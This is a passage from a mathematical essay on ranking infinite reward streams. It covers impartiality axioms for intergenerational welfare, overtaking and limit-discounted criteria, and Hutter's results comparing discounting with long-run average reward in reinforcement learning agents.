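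Under some other diffuse charges, an optimal policy exists, but the agent has to count steps to follow it. Suppose a charge gives half of its weight to steps 1, 5, 9, ... and the other half to steps 4, 8, 12, .... The agent gets a value of 1 by alternating between T and B, starting with T. A stationary policy that chooses T with probability q earns q on the first half of the weight and 1 − q on the second, so its value is 1/2 whatever q is.

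To rule out optimal policies altogether, Flesch and colleagues use a more elaborate charge μ. They start with φ, a charge that agrees with long-run frequencies wherever these exist. Half of μ's weight comes from restricting φ to the odd steps and doubling it, which gives a charge with total weight 1 on those steps.

The other half of μ is a charge μ* spread over ever sparser sets of even steps. Let Eₙ be the set of multiples of 2ⁿ, and let μₙ be φ restricted to Eₙ and multiplied by 2ⁿ, so that μₙ gives Eₙ a weight of 1. For any set of steps, the weights under μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, ... form a bounded stream, and the set's weight under μ* is the value φ gives that stream. Since Eₙ contains all the later sets, it has a weight of 1 under every μₘ with m ≥ n, and therefore under μ*. So μ* gives a weight of 1 to the multiples of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on, although no step belongs to all of these sets.

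To do well on the odd half, the agent should choose T almost always. To do well on μ*, it is enough to earn 1 at every multiple of 2ⁿ for a single n, however large. The agent can do this by choosing B just before each multiple of 2ⁿ and T at all other odd steps. It then misses a share 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the rewards at odd steps and earns everything that counts under μ*, so the policy is worth

(1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹)/2 + 1/2 = 1 − 2^(−n).

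With n = 2, the agent chooses B at steps 3, 7, 11, ... and gets 3/4. With n = 3, it chooses B at steps 7, 15, 23, ... and gets 7/8. The supremum over all policies is 1, but an agent that never chooses B gets only 1/2.

No other policy reaches 1, even if it randomises. Suppose one did, and let W be the set of steps at which its expected reward is above 1/2. Both halves of μ must then give W weight 1, because any weight outside W would bring the value below 1. The expected rewards in each pair of steps sum to 1, so W contains at most one step of each pair.

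Suppose first that μₙ gives W a positive weight for some n. Then φ gives a positive weight to the multiples of 2ⁿ that belong to W. Shifting a set by one step doesn't change its weight under φ, so the odd steps just before these multiples have the same positive weight. None of these odd steps belong to W, so W is missing a positive share of the odd half, which contradicts its weight of 1 there. If instead W has a weight of 0 under every μₙ, then it also has a weight of 0 under μ*, which is again a contradiction.

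Under the charge μ, a stream can lose value when its rewards arrive earlier. A reward of 1 at each of the steps 4, 8, 12, ... is worth 1/2, since these steps have weight 1 under μ*. If these rewards arrive two steps earlier, at steps 2, 6, 10, ..., the stream is worth 0. The time value of money principle rules out such charges, because the second stream's running total is never below the first's and so the second stream should be worth at least as much.

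## Which principles single out the long-run average?

Suppose each number in a stream measures the well-being of one generation. Ranking streams then means ranking possible histories, and a discount factor below 1 makes later generations count for less. At γ = 0.99, people a hundred generations from now get about 37% of the weight of people alive today. Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Economists have since proposed principles for ranking streams without favouring earlier generations and determined which rankings satisfy them. The long-run average satisfies most of these principles, but it ignores anything that happens to only finitely many generations.

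### Principles that conflict

Three principles look hard to reject:

- Finite anonymity: if finitely many generations trade places, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.
- Strong Pareto: raising at least one reward and lowering none makes a stream better.
- Continuity: suppose some streams approach a stream y, so that the largest gap at any step shrinks to 0. If they are all at least as good as z, so is y, and if they are all at most as good as z, so is y.

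No ranking satisfies strong Pareto, continuity and indifference to finite rearrangements together, a conflict that goes back to Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965). Let x be a stream that starts with 1 and then lists every fraction from 0 to 1, and let y be the same stream with 0 in place of the opening 1. By strong Pareto, x is better than y. Now suppose we rearrange x using the later steps where its values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. We move the 0 to the first step, the 0.1 to where the 0 was, the 0.2 to where the 0.1 was and so on, and put the opening 1 where the 0.9 was. Only eleven rewards have moved, so the new stream is as good as x, yet it differs from y by at most 0.1 at every step. Spacing the values 0.01 or 0.001 apart instead, and so on, brings the new stream as close to y as we like. By continuity, y is then at least as good as x, which contradicts strong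 Pareto.

Even without continuity, no real-valued score for streams satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, as Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003. Suppose such a score exists for streams of 0s and 1s, and let q₁, q₂, q₃, ... be a list of the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) have a 1 at step n exactly when qₙ < r, and let y(r) be x(r) with its first 0 changed to 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) scores higher than x(r). If s is greater than r, then x(s) has infinitely many 1s that x(r) lacks. By finite anonymity, we can move the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those steps without changing its score, and x(s) still scores higher by strong Pareto. So the gap between the scores of x(r) and y(r) doesn't overlap the gap for any other r. Each gap must then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between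 0 and 1 than fractions.

Complete rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto exist if they don't have to be based on numerical scores. But in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) report that proving their existence requires the axiom of choice, and that every explicitly described ranking that satisfies both conditions leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

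### What the average ignores

The long-run average is a continuous score and satisfies finite anonymity, so it must violate strong Pareto. A gain of a million for one generation leaves it unchanged, as do gains for infinitely many generations if they are sparse enough, such as those at prime-numbered steps. Even a gain for every generation can leave it unchanged. For example, the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... gives every generation more than 0, 0, 0, ..., but both have an average of 0.

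The long-run average still satisfies uniform Pareto: a stream gets better if every generation gains at least some fixed ε > 0. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, point out that less is lost by giving up stronger Pareto principles when well-being comes in discrete levels at least ε apart. If everyone gains, each then gains at least ε, so the average always rises.

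### Nakamura's axioms

Kensei Nakamura's *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* adds two axioms to finite anonymity, uniform Pareto and continuity. One-generation additivity requires that adding the same amount to two streams at the same step doesn't change how they rank. Mean consistency considers what happens when every reward after step T in each of two streams, u and v, is replaced with the mean of that stream's first T rewards. If the modified u is at least as good as the modified v for every large T, then u must be at least as good as v.

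Nakamura proves that a complete ranking of the bounded streams with a long-run average satisfies these five axioms exactly when it ranks them by that average.

Finite anonymity and one-generation additivity together imply that it doesn't matter which generation receives a given amount. Take two streams that begin 3, 1 and 2, 2 and are otherwise identical. Adding 1 to the second reward of each gives 3, 2 and 2, 3. These are equally good by finite anonymity, so the original streams are equally good by one-generation additivity. By repeating such transfers, we can level the first T rewards of any stream to their mean. If every later reward equals that mean, the original stream is as good as a constant stream, and uniform Pareto ranks constant streams by the size of their reward.

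Suppose that u has a higher average than v. Lower every reward of u by an ε small enough that its average stays above v's. From some step on, the lowered stream's means exceed v's, so mean consistency makes it at least as good as v. Since u is better than the lowered stream, u is strictly better than v. Now suppose that the averages are equal. Raising every reward of u by any ε > 0 makes it better than v, by the argument above. As ε shrinks to 0, continuity makes u itself at least as good as v. The same argument with the streams exchanged makes v at least as good as u, so the two tie.

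None of the five axioms is redundant, because dropping any one of them lets in a different ranking.

| Axiom dropped | A ranking that satisfies the other four |
|---|---|
| Uniform Pareto | All streams are equally good |
| Finite anonymity | By the first reward alone |
| One-generation additivity | By the greatest lower bound of the rewards |
| Mean consistency | By the liminf of the rewards |
| Continuity | A complete ranking that puts u above v whenever u's running total is higher from some step on |

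Nakamura argues that mean consistency does not assume the conclusion, because many other rankings satisfy it, including the one by greatest lower bound in the table. It does assume that we judge a stream by its beginnings, taken in chronological order. Earlier axioms of this type gave both streams the same continuation after step T. A ranking that is unaffected by finite beginnings ties all such pairs, so under those axioms it would have to rank all streams as equally good.

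A second set of axioms, based on repeating streams, leads to the same theorem. Under periodic anonymity, rearranging the rewards within a cycle, in the same way in every cycle, leaves a stream equally good. So 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... are equally good, although no finite number of swaps turns one into the other. Under periodic additivity, adding the same repeating stream to two others doesn't change their order. The axiom that replaces mean consistency compares the streams made by repeating the first kT rewards of u and of v forever. If, for some k, u's repeated stream is at least as good as v's for every T, then u must be at least as good as v.

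### Streams that have no average

On the set of all bounded streams, the five axioms no longer determine the ranking. Nakamura proves that they allow any continuous score W with these properties:

- W equals the long-run average wherever that exists.
- W is higher for u than for v if u's reward exceeds v's by at least some ε > 0 at every step from some point on.
- W is never lower for u than for v if u's running total is at least v's from some step on.

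It follows that W always lies between the lower and the upper average, by much the same argument as for patient valuations.

The lower average, the lower Abel limit, the upper Abel limit and the upper average all satisfy the axioms. They give the doubling-block stream the values 1/3, about 0.497, about 0.503 and 2/3. So the axioms don't determine whether an agent should be cautious or optimistic about streams whose averages don't converge.

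Nakamura says the periodic axioms allow a different class of rankings, describes a trade-off between the two classes, and leaves their exact relationship open. For bounded streams, the two classes are the same. The periodic axioms require W to follow comparisons of running totals made only at every k-th step. If u's total is at least v's at all of those steps, it can fall behind in between by only a bounded amount. Adding ε to every reward of u eventually makes up for this shortfall, so W is at least as high for the raised stream as for v. Letting ε go to 0, continuity gives the same result for u itself. Conversely, if one stream's total is at least another's from some step on, we can choose k larger than that step. If one stream has a lasting advantage of at least ε per step, that advantage outweighs any early deficit by step k when k is large enough.

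If we also require full additivity, meaning that adding any stream to both sides of a comparison leaves the order unchanged, W must be linear. The rankings are then exactly those given by Neyman's patient valuations. Nakamura also derives bounds from the Cesàro means at every k-th step and calls them tighter, but for bounded streams these bounds equal the lower and upper averages.

### Other routes to the average

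Finite anonymity requires indifference only to rearrangements that move finitely many generations. The long-run average violates the stronger requirement of indifference to every rearrangement. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ... both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a rearrangement of the other, but their averages are 1/2 and 1/3. *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* (Marinacci, 1998) shows that this stronger requirement, combined with a preference for smooth streams, indifference to finite beginnings and some standard conditions, forces us to rank streams by the liminf of the rewards themselves. A stream of 1s with a 0 at every prime-numbered step would then be no better than 0s forever.

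Marinacci therefore allows only rearrangements that preserve how often rewards reach each level in the long run. Up to a technical condition, this leads to a score called the Polya Index. It is computed by averaging the reward over the last εT of the first T steps, taking the liminf as T grows, and then letting ε shrink to 0. The index equals the long-run average when that average exists. For the doubling-block stream it is 0, because the last 1% of the steps before each new block contain only 0s. Nakamura's axioms exclude the index because they require a value of at least 1/3 for this stream. Marinacci set out to find a foundation for the lower average, the standard criterion for streams without a limit, but did not find conditions that single it out.

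Luc Lauwers, in papers from 1995 and 1998 that Nakamura discusses, allows rearrangements that move step t to a step π(t) with π(t)/t tending to 1. Swapping each odd step with the next even step is allowed, because the one-step shift becomes negligible compared with t as t grows. For linear scores, this condition and a Pareto axiom again lead to the patient valuations. Nakamura's proof uses only finite rearrangements but also requires the consistency axiom.

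Other authors start from outcomes instead of numbers and derive the scale of well-being along with the average. Their key axiom is separability, under which steps where two streams agree don't affect how the streams are ranked. Pivato (2020), in *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility*, derives a continuous scale this way. Li and Wakker don't need to assume continuity, because they can measure well-being by how often outcomes occur in long repeating streams. If a middling outcome forever is as good as a repeating stream with 7 good outcomes and 3 bad ones in every 10 steps, then middling counts as 0.7 on a scale where bad is 0 and good is 1.

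Their axioms at first concern only repeating streams: separability, fairness within a cycle, and an Archimedean condition by which enough repetitions of any improvement outweigh any fixed loss. They then compare other streams by using repeating ones. One stream is better than another exactly when two unequal repeating streams fit between all their sufficiently long beginnings. This handles streams that have an average, but not the doubling-block stream, whose beginnings keep alternating between better and worse than some repeating streams.

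All of this depends on the order of the steps. Li and Wakker note that averaging makes sense only where there is a natural order, as with successive generations. People spread across an infinite universe have no such order. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* nevertheless defends averaging well-being over both space and time.

### Comparing streams by their differences

We can keep strong Pareto and finite anonymity if we accept that some pairs of streams have no ranking. One way is the overtaking criterion, by which u is at least as good as v if u's running total is at least v's from some step on. (Nakamura calls this catching-up.) In Jonsson and Voorneveld's terminology, the catching-up criterion also tolerates shortfalls in the running total that shrink to 0. Their own criterion, limit-discounted utilitarianism, makes u at least as good as v if the liminf of

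(u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + ...

as γ approaches 1 is at least 0. The missing factor 1−γ is what allows single rewards to matter.

Take the one-trip robot that starts charged, with stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and the one that starts flat, with 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Both average 1/2. But the charged robot's lead in total reward is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which is never negative and keeps returning to 1, so overtaking and catching-up both rank it first. The discounted sum of the differences is 1 − γ + γ² − ... = 1/(1+γ). This tends to 1/2, so limit-discounted utilitarianism agrees. (The 1/2 is the difference in bias between the two starting states.)

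Suppose the charged robot can receive c for waiting one step before it starts. If it doesn't wait, it is ahead by 1 − c after every odd number of steps and behind by c after every even number, so overtaking and catching-up can't rank the two options if c is between 0 and 1. Under limit-discounted utilitarianism, the difference tends to 1/2 − c, so the robot should wait if it receives more than 1/2. Jonsson and Voorneveld generalize this to the principle that delaying a stream by one step is acceptable exactly when the compensation is at least the stream's long-run average. They prove that this principle, strong Pareto and full additivity together determine the ranking of every pair of streams whose difference has a finite sum or eventually repeats.

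The criteria don't always agree, even where they all give an answer.

| First stream | Second stream | Average | Overtaking | Catching-up | Limit-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 0, 1, 0, 1, ... | tie | first | first | first |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 0.4, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | tie | unranked | unranked | first |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 0, 1/2, 1/4, ... | tie | first | tie | tie |
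| 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, ... | the same, one step later | tie | first | first | tie |
| Doubling blocks | 1/2 forever | unranked | unranked | unranked | unranked |

In the last row, the difference in discounted value is (Abel mean − 1/2)/(1−γ), so it swings more and more widely as γ approaches 1. Limit-discounted utilitarianism can compare the doubling-block stream with any constant below about 0.497 or above about 0.503. Overtaking can't compare it with any constant strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

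Bounded totals don't guarantee a ranking. In an example from Jonsson and Voorneveld, an agent gains 1 at step 4, loses 1 at step 6, gains 1 at step 12, loses 1 at step 24 and so on, so its running total alternates between 0 and 1 over ever longer stretches. The discounted value keeps moving between about 3/4 and 1, so the criterion can't rank this stream against a single reward of 0.9.

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* reports a result by Adam Jonsson that limit-discounted utilitarianism can compare any two streams from certain Markov decision processes. For stationary policies in a finite MDP, this holds because the difference between their discounted values is a ratio of polynomials in γ, which can't oscillate forever as γ approaches 1. The result doesn't hold for history-dependent policies, which can produce the doubling-block stream.

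Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no real-valued score preserves the overtaking criterion. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead assigns streams values from the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, so that a single reward can still count when the total is infinite.

### Should all times count alike?

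The basic argument for impartiality is that when someone lives doesn't affect how much their well-being matters. Another argument is that economists disagree about how much to discount. Dong-Xuan and Bich cite Martin Weitzman's 2001 survey of economists, whose rates for long-term projects averaged 3.96% a year with a standard deviation of 2.94 points. At the average rate, a benefit a century away has about 2% of its present weight. At a rate one standard deviation lower, it has 36%, and at a rate one standard deviation higher, about 0.1%. Dong-Xuan and Bich also argue that governments' spending on preventing climate change shows that we care about the distant future. This is weaker evidence for full impartiality, since a low discount rate could justify the same spending.

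The best-known theoretical objection to treating early and late rewards equally comes from Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that a continuous score must favour earlier rewards if it is sensitive to what the first generation gets and also stationary, meaning that putting the same reward in front of two streams never changes their order. This doesn't show that favouring earlier rewards is right. The long-run average is continuous and stationary but not sensitive to the first generation's reward, while limit-discounted utilitarianism is sensitive to it but doesn't provide a score. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) presents the debate as Ramsey and Suppes against Koopmans and Arrow.

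Some authors find the overtaking and catching-up criteria still too impatient, because both rank 1, 0, 1, 0, ... above 0, 1, 0, 1, .... They would prefer a tie, which limit-discounted utilitarianism doesn't give either. Jonsson and Voorneveld stress that this tie requires giving up strong Pareto or stationarity. If the two streams are equally good and the ranking is stationary, then putting a 0 in front of each makes 0, 1, 0, 1, ... as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... So 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is also as good as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which violates strong Pareto because the first stream is better at the first step and the same everywhere else.

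A more practical worry is that impartiality requires unlimited sacrifice. Ruining the first million generations would be worthwhile if every later generation gained 0.001. Li and Wakker accept that fairness makes any finite number of generations negligible. Overtaking and limit-discounted utilitarianism don't limit the sacrifice either, because a permanent gain of 0.001 eventually adds up to more than any finite loss. To limit it, we would have to give early generations extra weight, for instance by mixing a patient and an impatient valuation, which would violate finite anonymity.

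The chance of extinction gives an impartial planner a different reason to discount. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of being the last. The hundredth generation after the present then has about a 37% chance of existing, so its well-being gets that weight in the expected total, even though everyone who lives counts equally. With bounded rewards this total is finite, so an impartial planner can maximise it and doesn't need a long-run average.

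## How do averages and discounting compare in arbitrary environments?

In an MDP, the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Many environments have no such summary, and in some an early mistake can't be undone. But a policy still produces a stream of expected rewards, so a theorem about all bounded streams applies to every environment. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses this fact to compare averaging with almost any form of discounting.

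### Fixed weights and a moving start

An agent that has to learn about its environment will probably do badly at first. Hutter therefore asks how well it does from step k onwards, and lets k grow. Let w₁, w₂, w₃, ... be positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum, and let Wₖ = wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + ... be the weight that remains at step k. The future value at step k is

Vₖ = (wₖrₖ + wₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + ...)/Wₖ.

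If wₖ = γᵏ, then V₁ is the Abel mean, and Vₖ is the Abel mean of the stream without its first k − 1 rewards. The Abel limit is taken from step 1 as γ approaches 1, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the starting step k changes.

With geometric weights, the two limits are very different. Separating the first reward from the rest gives Vₖ = (1−γ)rₖ + γVₖ₊₁, and so

rₖ = (Vₖ − γVₖ₊₁)/(1−γ).

If Vₖ tends to a limit, the rewards must tend to the same limit. The one-trip robot's reward stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has an average of 1/2, but at any fixed γ its future value alternates forever between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ). These are the Abel means for a charged and a flat start, respectively.

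### Discounts with growing horizons

Other weights let the agent look further ahead as it gets older. The table follows Hutter's. The effective horizon is the number of steps that use up half the remaining weight. The last column, which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon, is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as step k does.

| Discount | Weight wₖ | Remaining weight Wₖ | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon Wₖ/wₖ |
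|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1−γ) | ln 2/ln(1/γ) | 1/(1−γ) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | k + 1 |
| Power (ε > 0) | 1/k^(1+ε) | about 1/(εk^ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about k/ε |
| Near-harmonic (from k = 2) | 1/(k(ln k)²) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about k ln k |

An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 69 steps at both step 1 and step 1,000. At step 1,000, the horizon is 1,000 steps under quadratic discounting and about a million steps under near-harmonic discounting.

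Quadratic discounting is equivalent to using a discount factor that rises with age. The weight on step k + 1 is k/(k+2) times the weight on step k, which is 1/3 at step 1, 0.98 at step 99 and 0.998 at step 999. Hutter favours quadratic discounting because it doesn't require choosing a time scale, such as 1/(1−γ), in advance. He also remarks that people aged k years rarely plan more than about k years ahead. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies discount factors that change over time more generally.

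### Hutter's theorems

For any bounded stream and any weights of the kind described above, Hutter proves three results:

- If the long-run average and the limit of Vₖ both exist, they are equal.
- If the quasi-horizon grows at least linearly with k, then Vₖ has a limit whenever the long-run average exists.
- If the quasi-horizon grows at most linearly with k, then the long-run average exists whenever Vₖ has a limit.

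Power discounts, including the quadratic one, meet both growth conditions. Under these discounts, average reward has a limit exactly when discounted reward does, just as the Hardy–Littlewood theorem guarantees for Abel limits.

The quadratic case has a short proof. The first reward has a share 1/(k+1) of the remaining weight, so Vₖ = rₖ/(k+1) + kVₖ₊₁/(k+1), which gives rₖ = (k+1)Vₖ − kVₖ₊₁. Adding this up from step 1 to step m and dividing by m, we get

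Cₘ = 2(V₁ + ... + Vₘ)/m − Vₘ₊₁.

If Vₖ tends to L, so does the mean of V₁, ..., Vₘ, and Cₘ tends to 2L − L = L.

For the other direction, we can cut the weights into horizontal slabs, as we did for the Abel mean. Each slab now starts at step k, so we have to subtract the rewards before step k. The result is

Vₖ = (1 + c)Mₖ − cCₖ₋₁, where c = (k−1)wₖ/Wₖ

and Mₖ is a weighted average of Cₖ, Cₖ₊₁, Cₖ₊₂ and so on. Under quadratic discounting, c = (k−1)/(k+1), which is always below 1. If the Cesàro means converge to L, then Mₖ and Cₖ₋₁ both tend to L and so does Vₖ. Under geometric discounting, c = (k−1)(1−γ) grows without limit. At γ = 0.99 and k = 10,001, the formula is 101Mₖ − 100Cₖ₋₁, so a tiny difference between two Cesàro means can change the future value a great deal.

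The first theorem has no condition on the horizon. Hutter constructs weights that alternate between long geometric and long near-harmonic stretches, so that the quasi-horizon has neither a linear lower bound nor a linear upper bound. It is still at least proportional to k at infinitely many steps. At those steps c stays bounded and, by the formula, Vₖ approaches the long-run average, so if Vₖ has a limit, it must be that average.

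Weights that sometimes increase can break the theorem. If all the weight is on even steps, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has a future value of 0 and an average of 1/2. Smooth weights can fail too. Take the stream with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, whose average is 1/2, and give step k the weight (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k². These weights rise and fall in ever longer waves that match the stretches of the stream, with the high weights on the 0s. The future value tends to 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. (Hutter gives 1/2 − 1/π, which is the value with 1 in place of 2 in the weights.)

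### When only one limit exists

Under geometric discounting, the future value of the stream with one 1, two 0s, three 1s and so on swings much more than that of 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Its stretches of equal rewards eventually become far longer than any fixed horizon, so at the start of a late stretch, nearly all the weight is on that stretch. The future value therefore keeps moving between near 0 and near 1. Under quadratic discounting, each late stretch has only a small share of the remaining weight, and the future value tends to 1/2.

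Hutter proves that the condition in the second theorem can't be weakened. Whenever the quasi-horizon fails to grow at least linearly, some reward stream has an average but no limiting future value. The construction uses runs of 1s that each take up about half of the remaining discount weight, but make up a share of the steps so far that shrinks to zero. At γ = 0.99, for example, runs of 69 steps spaced ever further apart give an average of 0, but the future value is above 1/2 at the start of every run.

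The doubling-block stream shows the opposite failure. Under quadratic discounting, at the start of a block of 1s, half of the remaining weight is on that block and a quarter is on the 0s after it. The last quarter is on later blocks, which repeat the pattern, so the future value V satisfies V = 1/2 + V/4, which gives V = 2/3. At the start of a block of 0s, the future value is 1/3, so it swings between 1/3 and 2/3, the same range as the Cesàro means.

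Near-harmonic discounting gives the stream the value 1/2. Let stretch j run from step 2^j to step 2^(j+1) − 1. The remaining weight at its start is about 1/(j ln 2), so the stretch has a weight of about

(1/j − 1/(j+1))/ln 2 = 1/(j(j+1) ln 2).

These are quadratic weights applied to stretches instead of steps. The rewards on successive stretches are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which average 1/2, so by the second theorem the future value tends to 1/2, the same value as the logarithmic mean. Convergence is slow here too. The future value is about 0.525 at step 1,024 and 0.5125 at step 1,048,576.

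With such a long horizon, the future value can also converge when the Cesàro mean does not. Suppose the reward is 1 from step k to step 2k − 1 for k = 2⁴, 2¹⁶, 2⁶⁴ and so on, and 0 otherwise. The near-harmonic future value tends to 0, because each block has a smaller share of the remaining weight than the last. But the Cesàro mean rises to at least 1/2 by the end of every block, then falls back towards 0.

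### The lazy immortal agent

So far the reward stream has been fixed. In Hutter's best-known example of what can go wrong when an agent chooses its stream, the agent earns nothing until it presses a button. If it first presses at step k, it receives a reward of (k−1)/k and nothing afterwards.

With a horizon of m steps, the agent should press at step m. As m grows, the best time to press moves later, so the limiting policy is never to press, which Hutter describes by saying that immortal agents are lazy. An agent that follows this policy earns nothing, although it could have earned a total arbitrarily close to 1.

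Every policy has a long-run average of 0, so the average provides no basis for choosing whether to wait. The undiscounted total differs between policies, but no policy maximises it, because pressing one step later always earns slightly more.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace the problem to a lack of continuity. A utility function on infinite histories is continuous if any two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Never pressing is worth 0, but a history that looks the same for a million steps and then includes a press is worth more than 0.999999. With finitely many possible actions and observations, a continuous utility function has an optimal policy. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous when the weights have a finite total, because the distant future then has little weight.

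The button problem is also a counterexample to a claim in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Lattimore and Hutter allowed weights with an infinite total as long as the expected value still to come fades to 0 under each policy, and stated that an optimal policy then exists. The undiscounted button problem meets this condition, since no reward comes after a press or without one, yet it has no optimal policy. The later version, *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), requires the value to fade uniformly over all policies, which excludes the button problem.

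With geometric discounting, the agent presses at about step 1/√(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, pressing at step 10 and receiving 9/10 is as good as pressing at step 11 and receiving 10/11. At γ = 0.9999, the best steps are 100 and 101. No policy is Blackwell optimal, because the best time to press keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

Quadratic discounting also makes the agent press, but at step 2, for a reward of only 1/2. Waiting until step 3 would raise the reward to 2/3 but halve its weight. A young agent with quadratic weights is very short-sighted. If we started the agent as though it were 100 steps old, by giving step k the weight 1/((k+99)(k+100)), it would press at step 8 and receive 7/8. But choosing the starting age is much like choosing a time scale, which quadratic discounting was supposed to make unnecessary.

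The loss can be permanent. Suppose pressing at step k gives the agent a reward of (k−1)/k at every step from then on. The agent could get a long-run average as close to 1 as it liked by pressing late enough, but with the original quadratic weights it still presses at step 2 and gets a long-run average of 1/2. Hutter's theorems hold for this reward stream, since its future value also tends to 1/2, but like the Hardy–Littlewood theorem, they apply to one stream at a time.

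### Agents that change their plans

An agent can also avoid infinite totals by planning a fixed number of steps ahead and moving the horizon forward at every step. Suppose an agent facing the original button looks only at the current step and the next one. At step k it can press now for (k−1)/k or press at the next step for k/(k+1), so it plans to press at the next step. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it never presses.

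Chess programs plan like this, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes them serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards like those in the example. A longer moving horizon doesn't solve the problem. Hutter's earlier paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* warns that even planning at step k as far ahead as step k² can lead to very poor policies. With the button, such an agent plans at step 10 to press at step 100, but at step 100 it plans to press at step 10,000.

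An agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the plans it considers best now will still be best when it comes to carry them out. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different list of weights at each step. They show that it is time consistent exactly when, at every step k, its weights for the remaining steps are a positive multiple of the weights it gave those steps at step 1.

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how plans rank, so this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. If the relative weight of two future steps changes as the agent gets older, we can offer a choice between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, with sizes chosen so that the agent first prefers one and later switches to the other.

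Robert Strotz's 1955 result follows as a special case. If a reward's weight depends only on its delay, consistent discounting must be geometric, meaning that each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor. But weights can depend on the step number instead. Quadratic discounting is consistent because it gives step 30 the same weight relative to step 31 whether the agent is at step 1 or step 29.

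For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal, for instance by giving a reward delayed by d days the weight 1/(1 + 0.2d). An agent with quadratic weights is impatient early on and would take $100 on day 1 over $110 on day 2, but it would wait from day 30 to day 31 for the extra $10. It would still want to wait when day 30 arrived, because its preference between rewards on two particular days never changes.

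*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) similarly distinguishes two properties of discounting. Discounting is multiplicative if discounting over a long delay is the same as discounting over each of its parts in turn, and time homogeneous if only the length of the delay matters. Exponential discounting has both properties. Quadratic weights tied to the step number are multiplicative, and hyperbolic weights tied to the delay are time homogeneous.

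When weights are tied to the step number, the best action may also depend on the step number, even when the state is the same. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises an earlier method for deep reinforcement learning with hyperbolic discounting for overlooking this. A method with time-dependent policies learned faster and reached higher returns.

Small inconsistencies in an agent's weights do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss using the agent's first set of weights, and bound it by the total amount the weights change from step to step before the remaining value becomes negligible. Rounding errors in geometric weights therefore can't cause anything like the endless delay at the button.

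An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game has an equilibrium, meaning a policy from which no single self wants to deviate at its own step, and there may be several. In their version of the button, pressing at step k gives a reward of k/(k+1), and the agent again looks only two steps ahead. It waits if it knows that its next self will press, because that reward is larger, and presses if it knows that its next self will wait, because any later reward is beyond its horizon. One equilibrium is therefore to press at every odd step, which gives it 1/2 at step 1, and another is to press at every even step, which gives it 2/3 at step 2. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies whether equilibrium policies exist when the agent's objective also rewards randomness in its choices.

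### Learning with a growing horizon

How far an agent looks ahead also affects how much it explores. Suppose it chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hutter notes that for every fixed γ below 1, an agent that maximises its expected discounted reward may settle on an inferior machine forever, because the benefits of testing the others would arrive too late to matter. With quadratic discounting, an agent can keep learning and eventually do as well as if it had known the payouts from the start. The same holds in MDPs where it can always recover from its mistakes.

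In arbitrary environments, a growing horizon can make good performance impossible. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. It measures the gap at each step between the best possible future value and the agent's own. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the Cesàro means of these gaps tend to 0 in every such environment. The agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough. Such a policy exists under geometric discounting, though no computer could run it, but none exists under quadratic discounting, where the horizon grows over time.

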